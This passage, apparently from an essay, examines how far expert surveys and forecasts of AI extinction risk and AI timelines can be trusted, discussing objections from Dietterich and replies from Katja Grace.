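The evidence would favour the lower figure by 20 to 1 only if the same two people rated more than 60 separate dangers of this kind and all of them passed harmlessly. If the worst happened, nobody would survive to check the estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify LEAP's most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other topics. This is worth doing, especially for medium-term questions about 2030 and 2040. However, with hundreds of panellists and few resolved questions, some will come top by luck. The institute would need to check that the same people stay ahead on new questions before giving their long-range views extra weight.

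### Are unexamined guesses worth having?

Thomas Dietterich, who read ESPAI's questions and declined to answer them, doubts that such surveys reveal much about the risk. He told Scientific American that he did not think most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and according to the magazine, nobody asks them to back up their predictions. He would rather fund research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complained that the questions never specify how people would die out.

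Dietterich is surely right that respondents give their numbers without careful analysis, since a 16-minute questionnaire leaves no time for it. But the objection applies equally to those who answered 0%, so someone who dismisses the worried researchers on these grounds can't cite the unworried ones as reassurance.

Katja Grace's reply in the AI Impacts FAQ relies mainly on what the survey shows about opinion. Even rough guesses from thousands of researchers refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. The guesses have to be sincere for this purpose, but they don't have to be accurate. She adds that the claim, if true, would have been a strong reason for the public to feel reassured.

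Her argument removes a reason for confidence without supplying a reason for alarm. Passengers might feel safe on a ship because they have heard that none of the engineers is worried. If they learn that many of the engineers are, they lose that reason and would be wise to have somebody inspect the hull, but they still don't know whether it leaks. How much further they should go depends on how often engineers' worries have proved justified, and no such record exists for AI and extinction.

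Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and says that urgent, dedicated analysis of the issues is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. Her view of what should happen next is closer to Dietterich's than their quarrel suggests, but they differ over whether a survey is useful in the meantime. Grace thinks it is, because governments will have to act on somebody's guesses before the analysis is finished.

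More analysis might not bring agreement soon. Grace and colleagues list several attempts to forecast general or transformative AI with explicit models. One based on biological comparisons gives a median date of 2052, and another based on the research insights still needed gives a date after 3000. Most of the listed forecasts from people's judgement are much closer together, with medians between 2031 and 2060. These forecasters could agree because they have noticed something the models leave out, but it could equally be because they read the same news and each other's forecasts.

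An explicit model has an advantage over a bare number because other people can find the assumption that produced the date and argue about it. Written reasons also allow this to some extent, even when they are short. Epoch had only 33 written explanations for the revenue forecasts, but they showed that many forecasters had assumed the companies' revenue would double or triple each year, when it actually grew nearly fivefold.
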